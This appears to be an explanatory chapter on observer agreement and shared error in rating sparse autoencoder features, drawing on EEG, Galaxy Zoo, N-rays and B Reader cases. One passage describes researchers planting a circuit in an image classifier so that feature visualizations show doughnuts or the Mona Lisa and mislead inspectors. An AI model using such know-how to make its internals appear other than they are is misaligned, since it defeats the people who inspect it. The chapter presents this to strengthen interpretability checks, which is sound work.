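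### Why early SAE ratings can't show agreement

Early studies in which people rated SAE features were usually designed to compare SAEs. In 2024, researchers compared a new design, the gated SAE, with the standard one. Five people rated 150 features from the language model Pythia-2.8B, and seven rated 192 from Gemma-7B. They answered "yes", "maybe" or "no" to whether each feature was interpretable, without knowing which kind of SAE it came from. The gated features scored 0.13 points higher on a scale from 0 to 2, with a 90% confidence interval from 0 to 0.26. A later study compared three designs in much the same way, with five raters and 405 features.

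Each rater saw features from all the designs, so a lenient rater raised every design's scores and the comparison remained fair. But only one person rated each feature. If Anna calls 70% of her features interpretable and Ben calls 50% of his interpretable, Anna may be more lenient or may have received more interpretable features. Nobody can tell from such data whether they would have agreed on the same features. The same is true of Jermyn's 412 scores, since he was the only rater.

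Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, rated 30 random features from each layer of GPT-2 Small. The percentage rated interpretable ranged from 60% to 97% across layers, with an average of 80%. They warn that the sample is small and that "human judgment may be flawed". These problems need separate treatment because a confidence interval accounts only for the choice of features. If 24 of 30 features are rated interpretable, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 63% to 90%. A stricter rater might have accepted only 15 of the same 30, and we can't detect that difference from one set of answers.

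If two people discuss each feature and write down one rating, that rating may be better, but they leave no record of how often they disagreed at first. Measuring agreement takes much less work than rating everything twice. A team with 405 features to rate can ask a second person to rate a random 100 of them independently.

### Three experts diagnose SAE features

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *DECODE*, provide a rare measurement of agreement between experts on SAE features. DECODE is a program that helps researchers find out why an automatic explanation of a feature fails. It displays 20 activating examples from four levels of strength, together with explanations by three AI models. The user assigns each feature to one of five categories:

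- "Well-Explained" means that the explanations capture what the examples have in common.
- "Missed Syntax" means that they overlook a pattern in the form of the words, such as a shared prefix.
- "Missed Context" means that they overlook a shared topic or tone.
- "Noisy Activation" means that the examples have no coherent pattern.
- "Incoherent Splitting" means that two features divide one concept arbitrarily. For example, one feature was active on words beginning with "sta", except "state", which had a feature of its own.

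Three experts with one to three years of experience in interpretability used DECODE on an SAE with 16,384 features from Gemma 2 9B. After a 30-minute tutorial, each worked alone for about two hours and gave a final category to between 85 and 106 features. A classifier trained on each expert's labels then labelled all the remaining features on that expert's behalf.

Cohen's kappa between pairs of experts ranged from 0.48 to 0.66. Only 33 features received a final category from more than one expert. The published totals imply that the three pairs had 16, 18 and 25 features in common. If the kappas come from those features, each could easily be off by 0.3 in either direction. The kappas suggest the experts agreed much more often than they would by chance, but they can't show which pair agreed best. The experts differed mainly in how strict they were when choosing between "Well-Explained" and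 "Noisy Activation".

Kim and colleagues also compared the labels with a reference set of 233 features, including every feature that an expert had labelled by hand. One author and an AI model, Claude Opus 4.8, first labelled these features separately. The author then read the model's reasons and chose the final labels, without seeing the experts' answers. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that these labels reflect one author's understanding of the categories, so the scores below measure agreement with that author more than accuracy.

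The score is macro-F1. For each category, F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of features the observer placed in the category that belong there) and recall (the share of features belonging in the category that the observer placed there). Macro-F1 is the unweighted average of the five F1 scores, so a category with 11 features counts as much as one with 100.

| Labels compared with the reference set | Macro-F1 |
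|---|---|
| Fixed rules applied to automatic scores, with no expert | 0.36 |
| Each expert's hand labels | 0.60, 0.65, 0.63 |
| Labels from each expert's classifier | 0.29, 0.23, 0.25 |
| Each expert's hand and classifier labels combined | 0.40, 0.37, 0.41 |
| Pairs of experts | 0.53, 0.54, 0.50 |
| All three experts | 0.62 |

The experts' hand labels matched the reference far better than the classifiers' labels did. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the classifiers, because the program had chosen many of these features for being ambiguous. But the classifiers also had very few examples to learn from, so small differences in the hand labels led to large differences in their output. The experts had labelled three, six and four features "Missed Syntax", and their classifiers extended this category to 70, 1,187 and 820 features respectively.

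Kim and colleagues recommend combining several experts' judgments because the group of three scored 0.62, while each expert's combined hand and classifier labels scored only about 0.40. Majority voting contributed little to this gain. Every feature in the reference set had a hand label from at least one expert, so the group's result contained no classifier labels. Replacing classifier labels with hand labels changed 259 answers and added a net 158 matches, while majority voting changed 21 answers and added a net nine. The group did about as well as a single expert's hand labels, which suggests that the main benefit came from labelling more features by hand.

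The experts added information beyond the automatic scores. The fixed rules recognised only 10% of the "Noisy Activation" features and called most of them well explained, while the experts recognised 67 to 87%. The rules did better on the "Incoherent Splitting" features, recognising 77% compared with 23 to 44% for the experts.

One expert read the AI models' explanations before reading the activating examples. For feature 10361, the explanations mentioned things that were "missing". The expert looked for that pattern, found few matches and decided the explanations needed revision. On a closer look, the expert noticed phrases such as "citation omitted" and changed the label to "Well-Explained". The expert reversed two more labels in this way. The other two experts first formed their own idea of each feature from the examples and showed no such effect.

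Kim and colleagues attribute the reversals to anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one encounters. With only one person and three features, it is hard to rule out that this expert was more willing to reconsider. Some of the reversals may also have been improvements. Still, people who read an explanation first will probably look for evidence that fits it, and two observers may agree only because they read the same explanation. Asking observers to write down their own interpretation before they see any explanation takes almost no effort.

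### Different thresholds and different perception

Low agreement can have several causes. *Assessing the performance of artificial intelligence in detecting electrographic status epilepticus* notes that agreement between EEG readers varies with the pattern they are looking for, their training, and their knowledge of the standard terminology. Signal detection theory helps separate two causes of low agreement, the observer's threshold and the observer's ability to tell two kinds of case apart.

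In the simplest version, every feature gives the observer an impression of some strength. The strength follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centered on 0 when the label doesn't fit and on a higher value when it does. The distance between the two centers is the observer's sensitivity, written d′. The observer says yes whenever the strength exceeds a threshold.

Suppose that Anna and Ben both have a d′ of 1.5, but Anna's threshold is 0.5 and Ben's is 1.25. The normal distribution then gives these results:

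| | Anna | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 0.5 | 1.25 |
| Hits (yes when the label fits) | 84% | 60% |
| False alarms (yes when it doesn't) | 31% | 11% |

Ben rejects more good labels and Anna accepts more bad ones, but they are equally good at telling the two apart. This ability, called sensitivity, is calculated as d′ = z(hits) − z(false alarms), where hits are the percentage of good labels accepted, false alarms are the percentage of bad labels accepted, and z converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve. Sensitivity is 1.0 − (−0.5) = 1.5 for Anna and 0.25 − (−1.25) = 1.5 for Ben.

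If the label fits half of the features and both observers get exactly the same impression from each one, they agree on 78% of them, with a kappa of 0.57. Whenever they disagree, it is then Anna who says yes and Ben who says no, so moving Ben's threshold to Anna's would remove every disagreement.

Now suppose they share a threshold of 0.75 and still have a d′ of 1.5, but form their impressions independently, perhaps because Anna notices grammar and Ben notices topics. Each is right on 77% of the features, slightly more than before, but they agree on only 65%, and kappa falls to 0.30. The disagreements now go equally in both directions, and changing the thresholds won't remove them.

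The first thing to check is therefore the direction of the disagreements. In the two batches at the beginning, Anna alone said yes ten times and Ben alone five times. With 15 disagreements, a split at least that uneven would happen by chance about 30% of the time, so it isn't enough to conclude that Anna is more lenient, though a split of 14 to one would be.

Graded ratings provide a second check. If Anna and Ben also score each label's fit from 0 to 10 and rank the features in nearly the same order, they have probably formed similar impressions and differ mainly in how well a label must fit before they accept it. Researchers can check the direction of disagreement and the order of ratings without the known answers they would need to count hits and false alarms.

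### EEG experts with different thresholds

Jing and colleagues tested this idea on doctors who look for epileptic spikes, the brief discharges that can appear in an EEG between seizures. Nine experts marked possible spikes in 991 recordings. The researchers grouped the marked waves by shape, kept one from each group, and added 660 waves from recordings without reported spikes. Eight experts independently classified each of the resulting 13,262 waves as a spike or not.

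On average, two experts agreed on 72.4% of the waves, with a Gwet's kappa of 0.49. Agreement between individual pairs ranged from 38% to 87%. Average agreement rose to 80.9%, with a kappa of 0.69, when Jing and colleagues compared only whether each expert had found at least one spike in a recording.

To find the cause of the disagreements, the researchers fitted a statistical model that used a wave's height, slope and other measurements to estimate how likely the experts were to call it a spike. They then chose a threshold for each expert, and the best-fitting ones ranged from 0.24 for the most lenient expert to 0.82 for the strictest. With these personal thresholds, the single model predicted a typical expert's answers with 80% accuracy (73 to 88% for individual experts). Fitting a separate model to each expert, which could weigh the measurements differently, did not improve the predictions.

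This is good evidence that thresholds caused much of the disagreement. But the model left about a fifth of the answers unexplained, and some of those may reflect differences in perception that its measurements couldn't capture. All but two of the experts had trained at the same hospital, so they may have learned to see spikes in an unusually similar way. Interpretability researchers from different groups could well differ more.

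Among people with less training, differences in perception are easier to find. *Measuring expertise in identifying interictal epileptiform discharges* compares experts, experienced non-experts and novices on the same task:

| | Hits | False alarms | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 80% | 18% | 1.8 |
| Experienced non-experts | 81% | 27% | 1.5 |
| Novices | 72% | 40% | 0.8 |

The d′ values are approximate because they come from applying the formula above to each group's median rates. On hits alone, the non-experts would have ranked level with the experts. The novices would need to learn what spikes look like, since a stricter threshold would reduce their false alarms but also make them miss more spikes. The test needed 549 questions to measure these scores, so a short quiz could not reliably separate an observer's threshold from their sensitivity.

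### Unclear categories and poor material

Observers can also disagree because the category is unclear. Suppose Anna and Ben both read "The 9.40 to Leeds is cancelled" among the examples for feature 9,214. Anna counts a cancelled train as a delay and Ben doesn't. They understand the sentence the same way and are equally strict, but they mean different things by "delays". Across many features, such disagreements would go in both directions, so they would look like differences in perception. Researchers can recognise the real cause only if observers write down their reasons.

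Clearer written criteria don't always improve agreement. In *Utility of the IFCN criteria for identifying interictal epileptiform discharges by experts*, Yuan, Katyal and colleagues (2025) asked nine EEG experts to classify the same 200 waves twice, at least 30 days apart. The second time, the experts also recorded which of six official criteria each wave met, such as a sharp shape or a slow wave immediately afterwards. The official advice is to require at least four. Agreement among the experts, measured by Gwet's kappa, was 0.48 the first time and 0.47 the second.

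One reason is that the experts disagreed about the criteria themselves. Kappa was 0.58 for the slow wave but only 0.27 for whether the wave's duration differed from the background. Splitting one vague judgment into six doesn't help much if several of the six are also vague. The experts had also all known the criteria before the study, and fewer than half watched each of the training videos. Yuan and colleagues mention an earlier study in which seven trainees agreed more after hands-on practice with the same criteria, but the practice may have just made them better at reading EEGs.

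A stricter rule would have raised agreement because the experts would have nearly always said no. Half of the waves came from a collection that other experts had already rated. If only waves meeting all six criteria had counted as spikes, kappa for this half would have been 0.87, but the majority of the nine experts would have recognised none of the 51 waves that most of the earlier experts considered spikes. Similarly, a rule that calls a feature interpretable only if all 20 examples fit perfectly could produce high but useless agreement by leading raters to reject nearly every feature.

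Observers sometimes disagree because the material is poor, even when the observers and the categories are fine. In *Quantitative artifact reduction and pharmacologic paralysis improve detection of EEG epileptiform activity*, four specialists read EEGs from critically ill patients. Kappa was 0.10 for the original recordings, 0.26 after software had removed interference, and 0.51 for recordings made while a drug paralysed the patients' muscles. The first increase could be due to chance, but the second was clear. The specialists improved without new training or definitions. Observers of features may face a similar problem if they see only a few words around each activating token, or only a handful of examples.

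### Matching the remedy to the cause

| Cause | Typical signs | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Different thresholds | One observer says yes more often, but both rank the features similarly | Anchor examples close to the border |
| Different perception | Disagreements go both ways and rankings differ | Practice on cases with immediate feedback |
| Unclear category | Observers agree on what the texts say but give different reasons for their answers | A clearer definition, or a new or merged category |
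| Poor material | Agreement improves when observers see longer or more varied texts | A better display |

Disagreement can have several causes at once. Disagreement about atypia in the breast biopsies probably comes from both an unclear category and different thresholds, since even the specialists had trouble with it. It makes sense to check the material and the categories first, because nobody can choose anchor examples for a border that hasn't been defined. Practice comes next and thresholds last, because an anchor example helps only if observers notice the same things in it.

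In DECODE, the disagreement between "Well-Explained" and "Noisy Activation" seems to come from different thresholds. Kim and colleagues suggest a shared codebook with anchor features for each category, and second opinions for borderline cases. The codebook could include a feature for which 15 of 20 examples fit the explanation, with a note on whether that is enough for "Well-Explained". "Missed Syntax" and "Missed Context" may need a different remedy. All three experts found this last stage the hardest. They suggested splitting it into two simpler questions, first whether the feature or the explanation is at fault, and then what kind of pattern the explanation missed. One expert said that patterns in word form were easier to overlook than patterns in meaning. This suggests a difference in perception that practice might reduce.

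Observers should give their answers independently before they discuss them. If Ben hears Anna's opinion first, he may adopt it, and their agreement will then be weak evidence about the feature. The breast specialists answered independently first, so we know that they initially disagreed on a quarter of the biopsies. *Diagnostic interobserver variability of atypia assessment in columnar cell lesions* describes a panel of 13 experts who also reviewed their cases, ten biopsies on which local doctors had disagreed, before holding two online meetings.

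A team that rates features could start with 100 of them, about half with labels that an earlier reviewer doubted. Two people rate the features alone, recording a yes or no, a score from 0 to 10 and a short reason for each. A month later, they rate 20 of them again. They then meet to discuss only the disagreements and sort each one by its cause. The team keeps both the original and the agreed answers, but calculates kappa only from the original ones.

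After changing the rules or the training, the team should measure agreement again on new features. It should also check how often each observer says yes, in case agreement has risen only because both observers now reject nearly everything.

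## Detecting errors that all observers share

A team can measure agreement carefully, find that it is high, and still be wrong about the features. Suppose 25 people rate how well the label "delays" fits feature 9,214, on a scale from 0 to 10:

rating = true fit + shared error + individual error

When 25 observers' individual errors have a standard deviation of 1 point, those errors nearly cancel out, and the average rating has a margin of error of about ±0.4. If all the observers also rate 2 points too high, averaging doesn't reduce that error. Adding 25 more observers who share it would make the wrong average look more certain.

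Observers can share an error because they had the same training, for example from an atlas with a mistaken category. They can also share one because they saw the same material. If they all read only the 20 strongest examples, they will all miss what the weaker ones would have shown. A shared expectation, such as the belief that every feature means something, may also lead them to the same error. AI models that judge features can share errors for the same reasons.

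Researchers need negative controls to detect errors that all observers share, because comparing the observers with one another can't reveal them. A negative control is a test case that no longer contains what the observers are looking for. If observers report it anyway, something else must be producing their reports.

### N-rays and the missing prism

In 1903 Prosper-René Blondlot, a respected physicist at the University of Nancy, announced a new kind of radiation, which he called N-rays. Physicists had discovered X-rays and radioactivity only a few years earlier, so another discovery seemed likely. N-rays supposedly made a faint spark or a patch of phosphorescent paint slightly brighter, and observers usually judged the change by eye in a dark room. About 120 scientists reported the rays in some 300 articles. Others, including Lord Kelvin and Heinrich Rubens, saw no change in brightness.

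The American physicist Robert Wood visited the laboratory in 1904 and described the visit in a letter to Nature, which Hines, in *What Ever Happened to n-Rays?*, reprints in full. When Wood couldn't see the spark brighten, his hosts told him that his eyes weren't sensitive enough. Such an explanation makes agreement among observers worthless as evidence, because anyone who disagrees is dismissed as unqualified.

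Wood then tested his hosts by asking them to watch the screen and announce when he put his hand in the path of the rays. They were never right, and they reported the screen as alternately bright and dark while his hand was still. In another experiment, a prism supposedly spread the rays into a spectrum, and the experimenter located its bright and dark places with a thin line of phosphorescent paint. Wood removed the prism in the dark, and the experimenter still reported them in the same positions. When Wood asked which way round he had placed the prism, the experimenter and his assistant were wrong all three times and blamed fatigue. Finally, a steel file held near the eyes was supposed to make a dim clock face easier to see, but a piece of wood of the same size and shape worked just as well.

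In the tests with the prism and the file, Wood changed the apparatus without changing what the observers believed about it. Their reports stayed the same, so they must have depended on the belief.

The laboratory also had photographs that showed the spark brightening. The experimenter had built up each image from five-second exposures, moving the plate by hand to alternate between exposures with and without the rays. Wood estimated that the spark's brightness varied by 25% on its own. The experimenter also always knew which exposure was which, so he could have held the plate a fraction of a second longer on one side without noticing. Wood proposed a better test with two sealed aluminium screens, one containing wet paper, which supposedly blocked the rays, and the other dry paper. One person would choose the screen and record the choice, while another took a dozen or more photographs without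 knowing it. Sometimes the same screen would stay in place for two or three consecutive exposures, so that the photographer couldn't assume it changed each time.

In the usual account, such as the American Physical Society's *September 1904*, Wood pocketed the prism and Blondlot still insisted that he saw the same pattern. Historians have found this version too simple. Mary Jo Nye attributed the affair more to the ordinary workings of French physics than to one man's delusion, and the sociologist Malcolm Ashmore argued that later writers had accepted Wood's account too readily. Evidence also suggests that stories of Blondlot going mad from the disgrace are at least exaggerated.

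Wood's letter is less dramatic than the legend. He names neither Blondlot nor the laboratory and mentions the missing prism in half a sentence. Some of his evidence is weak, since anyone guessing left or right three times has a one-in-eight chance of getting all three wrong. Wood also admits that he arrived skeptical, and nobody tested him. His conclusion is convincing mainly because several different tests gave the same result and many skilled physicists had already failed to see the rays.

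### Galaxy Zoo's mirrored images

Galaxy Zoo, a website where volunteers classify photographs of galaxies, provides a much larger and better-controlled case. In *Galaxy Zoo*, Land, Slosar and colleagues (2008) used votes from about 85,000 people on nearly 900,000 galaxies, an average of 39 votes per galaxy. For spiral galaxies, volunteers also recorded whether the arms wound clockwise or anticlockwise. Among galaxies on which more than 80% of the votes agreed, 18,471 were anticlockwise and 17,100 clockwise. Chance would almost never produce such a gap, and a real one would be a major discovery, because cosmologists assume that the universe has no preferred direction.

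The excess was suspicious because it was about the same at every distance and because volunteers in general clicked the anticlockwise button more often. A few careless people therefore couldn't explain it. Land and colleagues also gave more weight to volunteers who usually agreed with the majority, but this hardly changed the results. Such weighting can reduce the influence of careless observers but can't remove an error that the majority shares.

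To find out whether the excess was in the sky or in the observers, the researchers put new versions of 91,303 images on the website, some of them mirrored. Mirroring turns an anticlockwise galaxy into a clockwise one but doesn't change the volunteers' habits or the position of the buttons. If e is the true excess of anticlockwise galaxies and b is the observers' bias towards that answer, then

excess in original images = b + e

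excess in mirrored images = b − e

In the unmirrored images, the average galaxy received 6.03% of its votes for anticlockwise and 5.53% for clockwise, an excess of 0.51 percentage points before rounding. Most of the other votes went to categories such as elliptical galaxies. A real excess would have changed sign in the mirrored images, but anticlockwise still led there, by 5.94% to 5.65%, or 0.30 points before rounding. Half the sum of the two excesses gives a bias of about 0.40 points, and half the difference gives a true excess of about 0.11. The margin of error on the true excess is roughly ±0.14, so it could easily be zero. A random sample of galaxies that passed the 80% test both before and after mirroring contained exactly 739 anticlockwise and 739 clockwise galaxies.

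The unmirrored images in this comparison were black-and-white copies that volunteers classified during the same weeks as the mirrored ones. Land and colleagues could not use the original votes because the volunteers' behaviour changed from month to month, particularly after a newsletter brought a rush of visitors. If observers judge transformed images months after the originals, their answers may differ for reasons unrelated to the transformation.

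The bias distorted the totals because anticlockwise galaxies were slightly more likely to reach the 80% threshold. It did not make individual classifications in the 80% sample wrong, which would have required some 35 strangers to choose the same wrong button for the same galaxy. Similarly, most of the labels a team accepts may be correct even though its estimate of how many features are interpretable is too high. Land and colleagues corrected the totals by lowering the threshold for clockwise galaxies to 78%, but couldn't tell whether the bias came from human vision or the design of the website.

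Mirroring images doesn't remove a bias introduced before they were mirrored. Michael Longo randomly mirrored images before classifying them and still found an excess of anticlockwise galaxies in a sample of about 2,800. The sample contained only galaxies that looked reasonably clear to the eye, and Land and colleagues suspect that anticlockwise galaxies look clear more often than clockwise ones.

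The dispute has continued. *Evidence for a Preferred Handedness of Spiral Galaxies* (2009) again argued for a real asymmetry and reported no significant bias in its own data. *Reanalysis of the spin direction distribution of Galaxy Zoo SDSS spiral galaxies* (2023) used software instead of volunteers and argued that a constant bias could not produce opposite excesses in opposite halves of the sky. Even with software, the signal was significantly stronger in the mirrored images than in the originals, so software classifications also need to be checked against mirrored images.

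### A neuron with several meanings

Interpretability has its own example of an error caused by shared material. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) studied neurons in the last layer of BERT, an early language model from Google. They ran about 625,000 sentences from four collections through the model and read the ten sentences that activated each chosen neuron most strongly. For neuron 221, the top sentences from the question-and-answer site Quora asked what songs meant. The top sentences from Wikipedia passages began with dates and described historical events. Those from novels described characters taking objects, such as a business card or a walkie-talkie, out of a pocket or case.

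The researchers then rated sets of ten sentences without knowing how a program had chosen them. Some sets had activated a neuron most strongly. Others came from a random direction, meaning an arbitrary mixture of all the neurons, and the rest were sentences drawn at random. Two people looked for a pattern in each set:

| Source of the ten sentences | Both found a pattern | Only one did |
|---|---|---|
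| Neurons (25 sets) | 80% | 8% |
| Random directions (33 sets) | 82% | 18% |
| Random sentences (29 sets) | 14% | 38% |

The observers found far fewer patterns in the random sentences, so they were not simply imagining patterns. But random directions, which are arbitrary mixtures of neurons, produced patterns just as well as single neurons did, so a pattern is little evidence that a neuron is special. Agreement on the neurons was 92%, yet the same neuron had an average of 2.5 different patterns across the four collections. The two observers could therefore be right about what the ten sentences had in common without knowing what the neuron would respond to elsewhere.

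Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion partly to BERT placing similar sentences close together. The ten most extreme sentences in almost any direction are likely to come from the same cluster and so resemble one another, and the clusters differ between collections. The observers also contributed, with the strictest of the six finding an average of 0.56 patterns per set and the most generous 1.6.

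Some meanings did carry over between datasets. Within a single dataset, 23 to 30% of word-neuron pairs showed a steady trend, with the word becoming more or less common as the neuron's activity rose. Only 1.9% of pairs did so in all four datasets, but that is still far more than chance would produce. The study used whole sentences and single neurons from an old model, so its percentages don't apply directly to SAE features, but its advice to check an interpretation on several datasets still applies.

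### Pictures that don't match what a unit does

The display itself can also be misleading. Feature visualizations, the synthetic images that Borowski and colleagues compared with photographs, are one example. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) built networks in which these images show something unrelated to what a unit normally does. They added a small circuit to the image classifier InceptionV1. Part of the circuit distinguishes photographs from the synthetic images that appear while a visualization is being generated, with 99.5% accuracy. The altered unit responds to feathers in photographs but to doughnuts during visualization, so anyone who inspects the picture sees a doughnut. The researchers could also make units display the Mona Lisa. Altering every unit in the last layer reduced the network's accuracy only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

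Ten observers looking at such a doughnut would agree perfectly and all be wrong about the unit. Geirhos and colleagues consider this kind of sabotage unlikely in most situations, so they also examined an ordinary network. For each layer, they compared the activity that a visualization of, say, a cat produces with the activity that photographs of cats produce. On their scale, 1 means as similar as two photographs of the same class, and 0 means no more similar than photographs of different classes. The visualizations scored close to 0 for roughly the first two-thirds of the layers, and the similarity rose only towards the final layers.

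Geirhos and colleagues also proved that the images which activate a unit most and least don't determine how it responds to other images. For any typical neural network, another network exists with the same two images and very different responses in between. The two images therefore can't guarantee a correct prediction of a unit's response, but they can still help. In a study by Borowski and colleagues, people predicted a unit's response far better with synthetic images than by guessing. Geirhos and colleagues reasonably recommend using visualizations to form hypotheses but not to confirm them, and always looking at natural images as well.

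### Interpretable features from random networks

In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues tested saliency maps on networks with random weights. Heap, Lawson and colleagues applied the same idea to SAEs in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025). They trained SAEs on several versions of each model in Pythia, a family of language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights. One version was the normal trained model. Others had random weights, either from before training or from a later shuffle that preserved the typical size of the weights in each part of the model. In a separate control, they gave the trained model fresh random numbers in place of every token, so that two occurrences of the same word had nothing in common.

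An AI model wrote an explanation for each of 100 features per SAE, then used it to judge whether highlighted words in new texts activated the feature. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. Trained and random versions were easier to tell apart by their scores when the models were small.

The features differed more than their scores. Features from random networks were mostly active on one or a few words, such as "papers", "trainers" or "tasks". In the later layers of the trained models, features responded to a wider range of words, and some of these features also had good explanations. The explanations could make simple features sound sophisticated. One feature from a random network was active on "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark", but its explanation was about individuals or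 entities with authority over something.

Defenders of SAEs can reply that such features are real because the structure is in the text. A feature that is active on "tasks" describes the text correctly, whatever network it came from. Heap and colleagues take this reply seriously and show how a random network could preserve the structure. Suppose the list of activations x is a mixture of a few active causes out of many, so x = Dz, where z says which causes are active and D says how they mix. A layer with random weights W turns this into

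Wx = (WD)z

The mixture has changed, but the same few causes are active, so an SAE can still find them. Real networks also include steps that don't follow this simple rule. In small simulations, random networks seemed to preserve the structure despite these steps, and perhaps made it sparser.

The control with fresh random numbers supports the reply, since the scores collapsed when it removed the link between occurrences of the same word. But the reply supports only the claim that the feature is active on "tasks". It doesn't show that the network learned to represent tasks, because the untrained network yields the same kind of feature. A detailed pattern, which Olah and Jermyn would count as a "signal of structure", may likewise come from the text.

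Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained network and randomised parts of the SAE instead. In an SAE, each feature has a direction, which is what the feature adds to the rebuilt activations. In the mildest version, directions started at random and could move only a limited distance during training. These SAEs nearly matched ordinary ones:

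| Measure | Restricted SAE | Ordinary SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability of features | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Predicting a concept from single features | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Changing one fact without disturbing others | 0.73 | 0.72 |

Given tens of thousands of features, almost any concept will match some of them by chance, so a test that picks the best feature for each concept is easy to pass. Joshi and colleagues note that the same problem arises whenever people test many hypotheses on high-dimensional data.

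The restricted SAEs were only partly random. Each direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting direction, which allows up to 36% of its squared length to come from training. When Korznikov and colleagues froze the directions completely, the score for changing facts fell to about 0.6, and the SAEs rebuilt the activations much less accurately. Training the directions therefore improves some results, but the usual interpretability score is nearly the same after limited and full training. The researchers present their results as a criticism of the tests, not of SAEs in general, and suggest comparing any new kind of SAE with these partly random versions.

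### Controls for a rating study

These cases suggest four controls that a team can add to an ordinary study of feature ratings:

| Control | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| A second dataset | Labels that describe a collection of texts better than they describe the feature | Errors that both collections share |
| Features from a random network, mixed in unannounced | Patterns that observers would find without any training of the network | Wrong labels for features that do come from training |
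| Transformed inputs | A preference for one answer, position or wording | Bias in the earlier choice of cases |
| Hidden repeats | Unstable answers, and answers based on guesses about what comes next | Errors that observers make every time |

The second dataset should contain a different kind of text from the first. If observers labeled feature 9,214 "delays" after reading news reports, the team can test that label better with novels or computer code than with more news. The team should also compare how strongly the feature responds in each dataset, because the ten strongest examples in one may be weak compared with those in the other. A new pattern in the second dataset may mean that the label is wrong, or that the feature has a second meaning or a broader one that covers both patterns.

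For the random-network control, the team trains an SAE on a copy of the model with random weights and mixes its features with the real ones. Suppose observers call 80% of the real features interpretable and 65% of the random ones. Then only the 15-point difference might be evidence about what the model learned. With 100 features of each kind, that difference has a margin of error of about ±12 points, so a few random features would not be enough. The team should also match the two groups for how many different words activate each feature. Otherwise observers may notice that features activated by only one word tend to be the random ones, and use this to identify the controls.

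Showing observers randomly chosen texts tests whether they find patterns in any set of texts. Comparing a feature with a random direction in the trained model tests whether the feature is more meaningful than an arbitrary mixture of neurons, and comparing it with features from a partly random SAE shows how much the SAE's training contributed.

For text, transforming the input can be as simple as switching the order of the labels. Suppose observers must choose between "delays" and "changes to a schedule". If 70% choose "delays" when it comes first and 50% when it comes second, the arithmetic from Galaxy Zoo gives an average of 60% and a 10-point advantage for whichever label comes first. This control would not help if someone had already discarded all the features that looked unclear.

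Hidden repeats take the least work. A team that already shows some features twice to check consistency can reorder the texts the second time and occasionally show the two versions back to back, as Wood proposed for his screens. Observers who expect every case to be new may then report a difference that isn't there. Consistent answers are only weak evidence against a shared error, since the Galaxy Zoo volunteers would probably have shown the same bias on every repeat.

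Wood could surprise his hosts with his tests only once. A team that works together for months should tell its observers that each batch contains controls, without saying which items they are or how many there are. Knowing this may make observers stricter, so the team should give the same notice before every batch it intends to compare.

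## Testing judges on cases with known answers

To measure how often observers are right about the patterns a model has learned, a team needs cases whose answers it already knows. Features from a random network can't provide this measurement, though they can show that observers find patterns the model never learned. Doctors in the United States have taken examinations with known answers since 1976, and some who passed went on to make serious errors at work.

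### The B Reader examination

A 1969 law gave American coal miners the right to regular chest X-rays. *The National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health B Reader Certification Program* (Halldin, Hale and colleagues, 2019) describes how the screening programme first tried to make the readings reliable. An A Reader, typically a local doctor with two days of training, classified each X-ray. A B Reader, one of 24 experienced radiologists, then classified it again. If the two disagreed, a C Reader decided. The readings still varied far too much, and doctors with less training tended to find more disease. NIOSH, which ran the programme, therefore had Johns Hopkins University develop an examination, and doctors who pass it become certified B Readers.

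In the original version, candidates had six hours to classify 125 X-rays on the ILO scale. Examiners compared their answers with an expert panel's and awarded up to 100 points. Candidates needed 50 to pass. Sixty of the points were for assessing small marks on the X-rays: 20 for recognizing whether there were any, 10 for not rating them systematically higher or lower than the panel did, and 30 for consistency.

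Because the examiners scored bias and consistency separately, they could tell whether a candidate needed to adjust their threshold or needed more practice.

B Readers had to pass a shorter examination every four years to stay certified. The results for 1987 to 2018 look very different for newcomers and for those renewing:

| | Initial examination | Recertification |
|---|---|---|
| X-rays | 125 | 50 |
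| Time allowed | 6 hours | 3 hours |
| Median score | 44.3 | 59.2 |
| Average pass rate | 40.4% | 82.6% |

Experience may explain only part of the difference, since everyone who took the recertification examination had already passed once. That examination also gave more weight to diseases caused by asbestos, so the two sets of scores aren't strictly comparable.

Candidates who failed the examination missed small marks about as often as those who passed, around 7% of the time, but they reported small marks that the panel hadn't seen about twice as often. The examination therefore mostly kept out doctors who reported too many marks.

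Adding up the points let candidates make up for a bad section elsewhere, a drawback shared by Turner and Jermyn's rubric for features. Doctors who passed the initial examination averaged only 2.4 points out of 10 on disease of the pleura, the lining of the lungs. NIOSH has since introduced a revised 72-image examination in which candidates must pass all five sections: general knowledge, image quality, small marks, large marks and the pleura. The answers still come from experts' classifications, and near misses often earn partial credit. Certification now lasts five years.

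Candidates may retake the examination as often as they like, usually after waiting 90 days. Someone with a 40% chance of passing each time has a 78% chance of passing within three attempts, so a certificate from a third attempt is weaker evidence of skill than one from a first. Any similar test for people who rate features should record the number of attempts.

### Certified readers who went wrong

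Paul Wheeler, a certified B Reader, led a group of radiologists at Johns Hopkins. Coal companies often hired the group when miners claimed compensation for black lung, the pneumoconiosis caused by coal dust. According to the Center for Public Integrity's *Johns Hopkins medical unit rarely finds black lung* (2013), Wheeler read more than 3,400 X-rays in over 1,500 cases decided since 2000 and never found complicated black lung, the severe form of the disease. If only one in 100 of those miners had it, an accurate reader would have found about 15 cases.

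Wheeler said his readings were more honest than other doctors' because he acknowledged the limits of X-rays, offered alternative diagnoses and asked for biopsies. The university called him an established radiologist in good standing. But the autopsy of one miner, Steve Day, contradicted him. Three specialists who read the autopsy report told the Center for Public Integrity that Day's case was one of the most severe they had seen. The Center also reported that the US Department of Labor later told about 1,100 miners that their claims may have been wrongly denied because of Wheeler's readings.

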